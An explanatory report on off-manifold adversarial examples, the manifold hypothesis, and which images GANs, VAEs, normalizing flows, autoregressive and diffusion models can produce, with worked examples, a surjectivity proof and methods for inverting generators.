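# Off-manifold adversarial examples and images outside the range of a generative model

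## What are adversarial examples, data manifolds and generator ranges?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would still label it correctly. The best-known cases are images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made barely visible changes to a handful of assorted photographs and got a neural network to label them all as ostriches. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. One influential explanation for adversarial examples is that a small alteration may push an image out of that part, into a region where the classifier had no training data.

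Testing this idea, or building a defence on it, requires a description of the set of natural images, which nobody has. Researchers therefore often use a generative model instead, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, and treat the images it can produce (its range) as if they were the natural ones. The two sets overlap but are not identical, and treating them as interchangeable causes a good deal of confusion in this subject.

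### Images as points, classifiers as divisions of space

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. In general, an image x with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, with each coordinate scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier assigns a label to every point in this space, almost all of which look like television static. These labels divide the space into regions, and the surfaces between the regions are called decision boundaries.

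An adversarial example is an image x altered to x + δ so that it crosses the classifier's decision boundary but not the boundary a person would draw. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe these as two boundaries in the same space. With enough data, the two roughly agree where there were training examples. Elsewhere the classifier extrapolates, and its boundary may run very close to an image whose label no person would doubt.

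"A small amount" needs a measure. The perturbation budget ε is the largest δ that the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Adding 0.03 to all 784 values of a small image gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.84. Changing one value by 0.84 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 28 times larger. So an ℓ∞ budget permits a faint change everywhere, while an ℓ2 budget also permits a strong change in a few places. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that computers usually use to store brightness. Both norms only roughly measure what a person would notice, and they are popular mainly because they are easy to compute.

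Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used a numerical search for approximate solutions. It succeeded for every image on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise about sixteen times larger left about half the digits correctly labelled. The errors therefore depend heavily on the direction of the change as well as its size, and a random direction is rarely harmful.

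Most later work fixes the budget and searches within it for the change that maximises the classifier's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures and found that attacks of this kind can push performance close to zero when the models use a standard image encoder.

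Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little more than the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Its white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against such attacks, and is much harder to pass than a test against attackers who don't know about the defence.

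### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does to someone standing on it. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it, so a curve has dimension one and a surface has dimension two. The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This manifold is called the data manifold, and its dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

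The idea that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold is a hypothesis, and the arguments for it vary in strength. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) begin with a thought experiment in which pixel values are chosen at random until a natural image appears. In practice one never would, so natural images are extremely sparse among all possible images. But one can always deform a natural image slightly and get another, which suggests that the set of natural images has some smoothness. They also argue that the data must have a simpler structure than an arbitrary distribution, because learning an arbitrary distribution takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, and generative models succeed with far less. Measurements of intrinsic dimension also support the hypothesis.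 For images of the digit 1, which have 784 pixel values each, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives a range of 8 to 11 dimensions.

All this is strong evidence for some low-dimensional structure, but weaker evidence that images lie on a single smooth surface. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class of object. A handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1, and a 2 cannot gradually become an 8 without passing through shapes that are neither. To test this, they trained a separate generator on each class and compared these with one generator trained on all classes, using the same total amount of compute. The separate generators made clearly better images on three of five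 datasets. On a fourth, the difference was within the error bars. On the fifth, CIFAR-100, the separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) gives conditions under which noisy measurements can certify that a smooth manifold lies close to the set the data come from. Even then, the set itself may not be a manifold, because it could have branches, edges or a solid interior. For real images, researchers can rarely observe geometric quantities such as curvature, as Koulakis and Seibold (2026) point out in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*.

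Given this hypothesis, we can sort changes to an image by direction. An on-manifold change moves the image along the data manifold, so the result is another natural image, such as the same digit with a longer tail. An off-manifold change moves it off the manifold. The difference is one of degree, because sensor noise leaves even an unaltered photograph near the manifold rather than exactly on it. Haldar and colleagues reserve "on-manifold" for changes that would also alter a person's answer, while most authors speak of on-manifold adversarial examples when the change fools the classifier but not a person. This report follows the second usage.

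The off-manifold idea is usually traced to Szegedy and colleagues (2013). In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) credit them with the assumption that clean data lie on a low-dimensional manifold and adversarial examples lie close to it but off it. This is somewhat generous, because the 2013 paper describes low-probability "pockets" *in* a manifold, and the manifold it refers to is the one "represented by the network". The paper compares adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from an interval is practically certain to be irrational, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial examples might almost never turn up in a test set and still lie next to nearly every image in it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016)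 objects that the analogy doesn't explain why training should produce such a peculiar decision rule. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, an explanation that does not mention manifolds.

### Generators and their ranges

A generator is a function G that takes a code z, a list of numbers, and returns an image G(z). It may be part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real data. It may also be the decoder of an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder that turns an image into a code with a decoder that turns the code back into an image.

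The range of G is the set of all images G(z) that some code z produces. A preimage of an image x is a code z with G(z) = x. G is injective if no two codes give the same image, and surjective if every image in the output space has a preimage. G can have either property without the other.

If an image x is outside the range, its projection onto the range is the closest image that the generator G can produce. This projection is G(z) for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖, and the minimum value is the distance of x from the range.

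An autoencoder gives a quicker estimate of the distance from x to the range. It encodes x and decodes the result, and the distance between x and the output is the reconstruction error. This error cannot be smaller than the distance from x to the range, because the output is in the range, but it can be much larger if the encoder produces a poor code.

A generator with one number as its code and two "pixels" as its output shows all of this at once:

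G(z) = (cos z, sin z)

The range of G is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. (The values here can be negative, unlike real brightness values.) G is not injective, because z, z + 2π, z + 4π and so on all give the same point. Every point on the circle therefore has infinitely many codes. Restricting z to the interval from 0 up to but not including 2π makes G injective without changing its range. G is also not surjective, because most of the plane lies off the circle.

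Take the point x = (1.2, 0). It has no preimage, because its distance from the origin is 1.2 and every point G(z) is at distance 1. Its squared distance from G(z) is

(cos z − 1.2)² + sin² z = 2.44 − 2.4 cos z

which is smallest when cos z = 1. The minimum is 0.04, so x lies 0.2 from the range and projects to (1, 0). The projection is unique even though the code is not: 0, 2π and −2π all serve equally well. Now suppose an encoder reads every angle 0.1 radians too high. For (1.2, 0) the reconstruction error is then about 0.23 instead of 0.2. For (1, 0), which lies in the range, it is about 0.1 instead of zero.

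The centre of the circle has no unique projection, because every point of the circle is at distance 1 from it. Koulakis and Seibold give the standard definitions. The medial axis of a set consists of the points with more than one nearest neighbour in the set, and the reach is the distance between the set and its medial axis. For the circle, the medial axis is the single point (0, 0) and the reach is 1, so any point at distance less than 1 from the circle has exactly one projection. But projection is unstable near the centre, since (0.01, 0) projects to (1, 0) and (−0.01, 0) projects to (−1, 0).

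If the circle is also the data manifold, an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 allows both on-manifold and off-manifold changes. From (1, 0), a step of length 0.2 straight outwards ends at (1.2, 0), off the manifold, while a step of the same length to another point on the circle ends at about (0.98, 0.20).

### Three sets that are easy to confuse

That "if" matters because, for a trained generator, the natural images, the range, and the images it produces with appreciable probability are three different sets. The third set depends on how often each code comes up, while the range does not. A model normally draws its codes at random from a fixed distribution, so some parts of the range appear constantly and others practically never.

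Suppose the natural images are two arcs of the circle, one from 0° to 80° (cats) and one from 100° to 180° (dogs), plus a short segment around (3, 0) that represents a kind of picture missing from the training data. The generator is the circle function above, and its codes are normally distributed with mean 90° and standard deviation 30°. Let "appreciable" mean at least a tenth of the peak density.

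| Image | Natural? | In the range? | Produced with appreciable probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87), at 60° | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0), at 0° | yes | yes | no, about 1% of the peak |
| (3, 0) | yes | no | no |
| (0, 1), at 90° | no | yes | yes, the peak itself |
| (0, −1), at 270° | no | yes | no, practically never |
| (1.2, 0) | no | no | no |

An image that the generator produces is in its range by definition, so long as the model adds no noise to the output of G. Apart from that, you can infer very little about whether an image belongs to one set from whether it belongs to another. Distance from the range is an especially poor guide to naturalness in this example. The natural image (3, 0) is 2 away from the range, the altered image (1.2, 0) is only 0.2 away, and the unnatural image (0, 1) is at distance zero.

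The image at the top of the circle illustrates a general result. Brown and colleagues prove that a continuous generator whose codes come from one connected region must produce a connected set of images, up to boundary points. If cats and dogs form separate pieces, a generator that produces both must also produce images between them, and in the example about a quarter of its output falls in this gap. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove a related result about probability. Under their assumptions, when the codes come from a mixture of fewer normal distributions than the data have separate pieces, the generator gives some images a density above a set threshold while the data distribution gives them a density below it. This result is more useful for models that can produce every image, because no image is outside their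 range.

A reconstruction error of zero proves only that an image is in the decoder's range, not that the image is natural. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that reconstructs every natural image perfectly may still decode unused codes into unnatural images, and may also reconstruct some unnatural images perfectly.

Some authors have separate names for the sets. In work on model inversion, where an attacker uses a generator to recover a classifier's private training images, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) distinguishes the "data manifold" of the private images from the "generator manifold" of the attacker's model. Work on adversarial examples often uses these terms more loosely. Xiao and colleagues make what they call on-manifold adversarial examples by changing an image's code and decoding the result, and they acknowledge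 that the true manifold is unknown and the generator only approximates it. Such an image is in the range of G by construction, but whether it is also on the data manifold depends on how well G approximates that manifold near the image's code.

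## Which images can a generative model produce?

The range of a generator depends mostly on how the network is built, so one can often work it out without looking at the training data. Some types of model have a range with zero volume, so they miss almost every point in the space of images, while others can produce every image, including television static and every adversarial example.

### Short codes: GANs and autoencoders

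The generator of a GAN and the decoder of an autoencoder usually turn a code of k numbers into an image of n pixel values, with k much smaller than n. In the circle example, k was 1 and n was 2, and the range was a curve, which has no area. However, some continuous functions of k numbers do fill an n-dimensional space. A Peano curve, for example, is a continuous function of a single number that passes through every point of a square. The proof that a generator's range cannot fill the space of images therefore has to use some property of neural networks other than continuity.

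Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave such a proof. The easiest case is a ReLU network, which alternates affine steps (multiply by a matrix, add constants) with the function max(0, a), applied to each value separately. Each of these ReLU units either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which units do which, the whole network reduces to one affine function,

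G(z) = Az + b

and the outputs of an affine function of k numbers lie in a flat piece of at most k dimensions. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so its range lies inside a finite number of flat pieces. Each piece has zero volume when k is less than n, as a sheet with no thickness has zero volume in a room, and finitely many zero volumes add up to zero.

A tiny ReLU generator shows the pieces:

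G(z) = (max(0, z), max(0, −z))

If z is positive, the output is (z, 0), and if z is negative, the output is (0, −z). The range is two half-lines that meet at a right angle. A point such as (0.5, 0.5) lies on neither, so no value of z produces it.

Arjovsky and Bottou show that if smooth, strictly increasing functions replace ReLU, the range lies in a countable collection of manifolds of dimension at most k, which again has zero volume. A function is locally Lipschitz if, near each point, its output changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Such functions cannot raise dimension, a more general fact that *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) applies to BigGAN, a large image generator. Ordinary network layers are locally Lipschitz, unlike Peano curves.

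If you choose every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the resulting image has a preimage is zero. Natural images are not random in this way, so this result doesn't rule out a generator that reproduces them perfectly. But *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) argues that sensor noise alone makes it hard to rule out any image as a possible photograph. If the distribution of photographs spreads over the whole space, even if very thinly in most places, then the probability that a photograph has an exact preimage is also zero. The generator may come very close to the photograph, but it won't match every pixel.

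Real generators produce images from codes that contain far fewer numbers than the images do. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) describes StyleGAN, which produces faces from a code of 512 numbers. Each image has 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,145,728 values in total, which is 6,144 for every number in the code.

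StyleGAN does have a second source of variation. Each of its 18 layers receives its own image of random noise, which settles details such as where individual hairs fall. One could reasonably count this noise as part of the code. There are two layers at each resolution, and the resolution doubles from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024, so the noise inputs number

2 × (4² + 8² + 16² + … + 1024²) = 2,796,192

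Together with the 512 this is still about 350,000 short of the number of pixel values, and the range has zero volume under either way of counting. (StyleGAN's layers also divide by a standard deviation, a step that Arjovsky and Bottou's proof does not include. The Lipschitz argument covers it as long as the divisor stays away from zero.)

The length of the code is only an upper limit on the dimension of the range. Designers pick a code that is "large enough" (*Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models*, 2017), and the trained generator may use fewer dimensions. For StyleGAN2, *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) estimates a local dimension of 44 at one point, under one setting of the method. Stricter settings give smaller estimates. These estimates are best read as counts of the directions that change the image substantially, because the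 method is designed to ignore weak ones.

An infinitely thin thread has zero volume, but if it is long enough, it can pass within a millimetre of every point in a room. Similarly, a generator's range can have zero volume and still lie close to a given image, so one has to measure the distance between them.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that there are only finitely many digital images of a given resolution, and any finite set has zero volume. For stored images we should therefore count images rather than measure volume. If each of the 512 numbers in a StyleGAN code takes 32 bits, there are at most 2 to the power 16,384 codes. With 8 bits per pixel value, there are 2 to the power 25,165,824 images. So for any fixed setting of the noise inputs, the share of images with a preimage is below one in 2 to the power 25 million. If the noise inputs count as part of the code,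 they hold about 89 million bits, more than the image itself, and counting no longer shows that most images lack a preimage.

### VAEs: two ranges for one model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that doubles as a probability model. To generate an image, it draws a code z at random, computes G(z), and in the textbook version adds noise to every pixel:

x = G(z) + σe

Here e consists of n independent, normally distributed numbers, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Without the last term, the model's range would have zero volume, like that of any decoder with a short code. Adding the term lets the model produce every image, because a normal distribution has positive density at every value. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) points out that this holds however short the code is.

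We can treat e as a second code with n numbers. For any image x and any z, setting e = (x − G(z))/σ produces x exactly. Every image therefore has infinitely many preimages (z, e), one for each z.

People who sample from a VAE commonly leave out the decoder's noise and keep only G(z), which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call a "cheat". The same trained model therefore has two ranges, depending on whether the noise is included. Describing an image as outside a VAE's range makes sense only if the range is defined without the noise.

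Counting the noise makes every image possible, but most remain extremely unlikely. If we add noise with σ = 0.05 to the circle generator, the point (1.2, 0) is four standard deviations from its nearest neighbour on the circle, G(0) = (1, 0), and its density given the code 0 is about 1/3,000 of the peak. With σ = 0.01, the distance is twenty standard deviations and the density falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the peak. Training tends to push σ down. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a result by Dai and Wipf which suggests that the training objective drives σ to zero when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold and the model can learn σ. With such a small σ, the model can produce any image in principle, but in practice it produces only images in a thin layer around the decoder's range.

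The same point applies to other generative models. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* recommends adding noise inside GAN generators, including at the output, so that the generators cover the whole space.

### Normalizing flows: one code for each image

A normalizing flow uses a code with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and builds G from steps that each have an exact inverse. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, used a flow called Glow, whose main ingredient is the coupling layer. This layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, leaves b alone, and rescales and shifts a by amounts that depend on b:

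a′ = s(b) × a + t(b),  b′ = b

The functions s and t can be complicated networks with no inverse. That does not matter, because b is still there in the output. To undo the step, one computes s(b) and t(b) again and solves for a:

a = (a′ − t(b)) / s(b)

A coupling layer is invertible as long as s(b) is never zero, which the design ensures. For example, if a = 3, b = 2, s(2) = 5 and t(2) = 1, the output is (3 × 5 + 1, 2) = (16, 2). Since the output still contains b = 2, we can compute s(2) and t(2) again and recover a = (16 − 1)/5 = 3. Between coupling layers, the flow mixes the values with another invertible operation, so that every part of the image eventually influences every other part.

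G is a chain of invertible steps, so it is invertible, and each image is produced by exactly one code. The distance from any image to the range of G is therefore zero. In most of Asim and colleagues' experiments, the images are in colour and measure 64 × 64 pixels, so the code and the image each have 12,288 numbers.

On a real computer, the inverse can fail. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite experiments in which trained flows were not numerically invertible, and explain this through the manifold hypothesis. The codes fill all n dimensions, but the data do not. To match the data, the flow has to flatten most directions almost completely, and undoing that greatly magnifies rounding errors. The mathematical rule that each image has one code therefore holds only approximately when the flow is run as a program.

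### Autoregressive models: every image has some probability

An autoregressive model generates an image one pixel value at a time, each conditional on the values before it. The probability of a whole image is the product

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each step, the model computes a score for each possible value, such as each of 256 brightness levels. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so these probabilities are too. The probability of an image is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it is positive for every image.

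A positive probability can still be very small. If a model gave each pixel value in a particular 28 × 28 image a probability of one in a thousand, the whole image would have probability 10⁻²³⁵², so nobody would ever see the model produce it.

Which images a model can produce also depends on how one samples from it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a model can give every output positive probability and still fail to be surjective when sampling is deterministic. If the sampler always takes the most probable next value and has no prompt or other input to vary, it produces only one image. Samplers that keep only the few most probable values at each step are also not guaranteed to be able to produce every image.

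### A surjectivity theorem

A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. When it works directly on pixels, the starting noise has as many numbers as the final image, so the argument from dimension does not apply. But unlike the steps in a flow, these steps were not designed to be invertible, and it isn't obvious which images they can produce.

Jiang and Haghtalab's main theorem fills this gap. It concerns a pattern found throughout modern networks, in which a block normalises its input, computes something from the normalised values, and adds the result to the original input. One common form of normalisation is layer normalisation, or LN:

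LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / s + β

Here x̄ is the mean of the n entries of x and s is their standard deviation. The vectors γ and β hold learned constants, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The important property is that LN(x) has a bounded length. However large x is, dividing by the standard deviation brings it back to a fixed size. (If all entries of x are equal, s is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which avoids the problem and keeps LN continuous.)

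The theorem is that if f is any continuous function from n numbers to n numbers, then

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

is surjective.

The proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to this theorem, any continuous function that maps a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

1. The values LN(x) all lie within some ball of fixed size. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so there is a number M with ‖f(LN(x))‖ ≤ M for every x.
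2. Fix a target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). A point that F leaves in place satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Rearranged, this is x + f(LN(x)) = y, so such a point is exactly a preimage of y.
3. For every x, the length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M. Let R = ‖y‖ + M + 1. Then F maps the ball of radius R around the origin into itself.
4. F is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some point x* of that ball in place, and g(x*) = y.

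A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let

g(x) = x + 2 sin x

In g(x) = x + 2 sin x, the term 2 sin x stands in for f(LN(x)), since it is continuous and never exceeds 2 in size. An input x reaches π when x = π − 2 sin x. The right-hand side always lies between π − 2 and π + 2, or about 1.14 and 5.14, so it maps that interval into itself and must have a fixed point there. It has three, at about 1.25, 3.14 and 5.04. All three inputs give π, so g is not injective, although only one input gives 0. The same reasoning works for any target, so g reaches every real number.

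Adding the input back is essential because 2 sin x alone reaches only the numbers from −2 to 2. Jiang and Haghtalab also show that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network without this structure can fail to be surjective. If all the weights that feed its first output are positive, that output can never fall below its constant term, because ReLU values are never negative. Weights with this property fill a positive volume of the space of possible weights, so they are not isolated exceptions.

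The theorem holds for any continuous function f, so no choice of training data or amount of training can remove an image from the range of such a block.

### Diffusion models

A deterministic sampler for a diffusion model repeats the step

x_new = x + h × v(x, t)

where t is the current time, h is the length of the step and v is the direction in which the network moves the image. If the network begins by normalising x, this is the theorem's pattern, with f as everything the network does afterwards, multiplied by h. Each step is then surjective.

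The whole chain of sampling steps is also surjective. For any target image, the theorem guarantees an input that the last step maps to it. That input becomes the target for the step before, and so on back to the starting noise. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that diffusion models with deterministic samplers are almost always surjective from noise to image, meaning that every image can be generated from some starting noise, regardless of the training data.

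Jiang and Haghtalab assume that normalisation is typically the first layer of v. Some networks put a convolution or another linear layer first, and for those one has to check the condition separately. But the proof only requires the term added to x to be continuous and bounded, and a network that normalises its values just before its final linear layer also meets both conditions. The proof still holds if a step first multiplies x by a nonzero number. It fails if the sampler's last step returns only the network's own estimate of the clean image, because that step doesn't add the input back.

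Other samplers add fresh random noise as they run. For fixed noise values, this only shifts each step's output by a constant, so a surjective step stays surjective. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) likewise describes score networks, which are closely related to diffusion models, as covering the entire space of signals.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues review proofs that an ideal diffusion model, with no error from breaking time into steps, produces only images on the data manifold. This is consistent with the result above, which concerns practical samplers. Near the end of its run, the ideal model has to move any remaining off-manifold point onto the manifold in a vanishing amount of time, so its corrections must grow without limit. A practical sampler takes finitely many steps, often stops slightly early, and uses a network whose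 corrections are bounded at each step, so it can reach images far from the manifold, although it will almost never do so from ordinary noise.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a preimage exists, but not that it is likely to be sampled. Suppose the input to g(x) = x + 2 sin x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The value 20 is in the range of g, but reaching it requires an input of at least 18, and the chance of drawing a number that large is about one in 10⁷².

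In high dimensions, noise whose length differs even modestly from the usual is extremely improbable. The starting noise for a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so its ℓ2 length is close to √3,072, or about 55, and nearly always between 53 and 58. A length of 70 would practically never occur. The proof shows that the preimage for a single step lies in a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1, which may extend far beyond these lengths.

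A preimage may also be hard to find. Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no practical way to compute it, and Jiang and Haghtalab stress that their result proves only existence. They were still able to use gradient descent to find inputs for which the last layer of GPT-2, an old language model, decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. These inputs were lists of numbers fed in directly, not text that a user could type.

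A generative model may be unable to produce some outputs even if its network is surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, is surjective when one controls the input at every position. But if the model feeds its first output vector back in as the next input, the second output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the first, so the model cannot produce every pair of outputs.

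### Latent diffusion

The most important question of this kind for image models is which space the diffusion runs in. A latent diffusion model first trains an autoencoder, then runs diffusion on the autoencoder's codes, and finally decodes the result. The full generator is a composition:

noise → code z → image D(z)

Here D is the decoder. If the diffusion stage is surjective, it reaches every code z, and the range of the whole model is the range of D. Otherwise, the model's range is only part of the range of D. The decoder has fewer inputs than outputs, so the argument from dimension applies to it, and its range has zero volume. The surjectivity theorem therefore holds for the diffusion stage but not for the whole model.

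*Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) studies an autoencoder, DC-AE-f32c128, whose codes are much longer than StyleGAN's. The autoencoder shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction and stores 128 numbers at each remaining position, so a 1024 × 1024 colour image becomes 32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 numbers. That is 256 times as many as StyleGAN's 512, but only 1/24 of the number of pixel values. The range can have up to 131,072 dimensions, which allows far more detail, but it still misses almost every possible image.

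The narrowest point in the chain limits the dimension of the range, even if later layers are wider. In *SPAE* (2026), a design for latent diffusion, an encoder produces a large code and a further layer compresses it into a smaller one. Diffusion runs in this small space, and a "lifting" module then expands the result to the larger size before the decoder turns it into an image. The lifted code has many more entries, but they are all functions of the small code, so the expansion adds no dimensions to the range.

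A text prompt does not let the model produce images outside the range of the decoder D either, as long as D does not take the prompt as input. The prompt only changes which codes are likely and which code the diffusion stage produces from given noise.

### When no image is outside the range

| Model | Numbers in the code | Range | Preimages of a given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN generator or autoencoder decoder | k, fewer than n | zero volume | none, for almost every image |
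| VAE, output noise counted | k + n | every image | infinitely many |
| Normalizing flow | n | every image | exactly one |
| Autoregressive, pixel by pixel | no fixed code | every image has positive probability | not applicable |
| Diffusion on pixels, conditions of the theorem met | n | every image | at least one |
| Latent diffusion | k, fewer than n | at most the decoder's range, zero volume | none, for almost every image |

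If a generative model can produce every image, no image lies outside its range. An adversarial example then has a preimage, just as the clean image does, and both are at distance zero from the range. Projecting the adversarial example onto the range leaves it unchanged.

Asim and colleagues ran into this when they used their flow to remove noise from pictures. They looked for a code that makes the following sum small, where y is the noisy picture:

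‖G(z) − y‖² + λ‖z‖²

The first term rewards agreement with y. The second penalises codes with a large norm, which are improbable under the flow's normal distribution, and λ sets the balance between the two. (The paper's symbol for λ is γ.) When λ was too low, the flow reproduced the noise, as expected of a model that can produce any image, and when λ was too high, it no longer followed the picture closely enough. The penalty did not help a GAN with a low-dimensional code, whose limited range made its results worse. With a well-chosen λ, the flow beat both the GAN and BM3D, a standard noise-removal method.

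A surjective model can produce every image, so "improbable under the model" has to replace "outside the range". Asim and colleagues make this switch explicitly. With a GAN, they count an image as natural if it lies in or near the range, and with a flow, if its latent code has a small norm. This is a different kind of test, because probability comes in degrees and someone has to choose a cut-off.

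An image's probability under a generative model is also different from how natural it looks. *Generative Flows as a General Purpose Solution for Inverse Problems* (2021) warns that a flow may give high likelihood to constant or random images. It also notes that the all-zero code, the most probable code under a normal distribution, decodes to a blurry and unlikely picture.

A model's computed likelihoods become less reliable as the model improves. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if a series of models, each with a density over the whole space, comes to match data on a set of zero volume, the densities must grow without limit on or right beside that set and fall arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else. A tiny change to an image can then change its likelihood enormously.

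## How is an image traced back to its code, and what if several codes fit?

An image has a preimage, meaning a code that produces it, only if the image is in the generator's range. Finding that code is a separate task called inversion. Researchers usually search for the code by gradient descent, train a second network to predict it, or run the generator's steps in reverse. Each method can fail, and all of them have problems when several codes produce the same image.

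### Searching by gradient descent

The search starts from a random code z and measures how far its image is from the target x:

loss(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖²

The gradient of the loss is the direction in code space in which the loss grows fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way,

z ← z − η × (gradient of the loss at z)

and repeats this L times, where η sets the size of the step. Only the code changes, while the generator stays fixed. The whole procedure runs from R random starting codes, and one keeps the code with the lowest loss. If that loss is zero, the code is a preimage of x. Otherwise G(z) is an estimate of the projection of x onto the range. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used such estimates to clean images before classification, mostly with L = 200 and R = 10.

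Restarts matter because the loss is not convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so walking downhill always leads to its lowest value. The squared distance is convex as a function of the image, but G bends code space, and the bends can create several separate valleys. Take again the small ReLU generator

G(z) = (max(0, z), max(0, −z))

and the target x = (1, 0.5). For positive z the loss is (z − 1)² + 0.25, which is lowest at z = 1. For negative z it is (z + 0.5)² + 1, which is lowest at z = −0.5. A search that starts from a negative code gets stuck at −0.5 and reports a distance of 1, although x is only 0.5 from the range. If the starting codes come from a standard normal distribution, half of all searches fail in this way, but ten restarts all fail only about once in a thousand times.

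In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) measured this on real GANs. Some of their targets were images the GAN itself had produced, so the true distance was zero. For one GAN, a single start came acceptably close for 67% of these images, and ten starts did so for 96%. If every start had an independent 67% chance, ten would fail for only about one image in 65,000, so some images must be much harder to invert than others. For another GAN, trained on pictures of bedrooms, the search recovered none of the GAN's own images exactly. L-BFGS, a descent method that also uses the curvature of the loss, needed about 50 steps where ordinary gradient descent needed about 500.

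More steps do not always help when the target is an adversarial example. Samangouei and colleagues found that increasing the number of steps, L, improved a classifier's accuracy on clean images. On attacked images, accuracy fell once L passed a certain value, because the longer search reproduced part of the adversarial change. Stopping early can therefore be useful because it restricts the search to images that are easy to reach, but the result may not be the projection.

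Inversion is intractable in the worst case. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, show that a single ReLU layer is easy to invert, since each positive output gives a linear equation for the code and each zero output gives a linear inequality. They also show that for four layers, deciding whether any code fits is NP-complete, even with only two outputs. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that, under a standard but unproven assumption, exact inversion takes time exponential in the length of the code. The problem is much easier when the weights are random. For such networks, Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, prove that if the layers grow fast enough, the loss almost certainly has a downhill direction everywhere except near two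 multiples of the true code, but trained generators have no such guarantee.

### Encoders

A trained encoder returns a code in a single pass, which is much faster than searching for one. In 2019, a search took Lei and colleagues several minutes on average for one handwritten digit.

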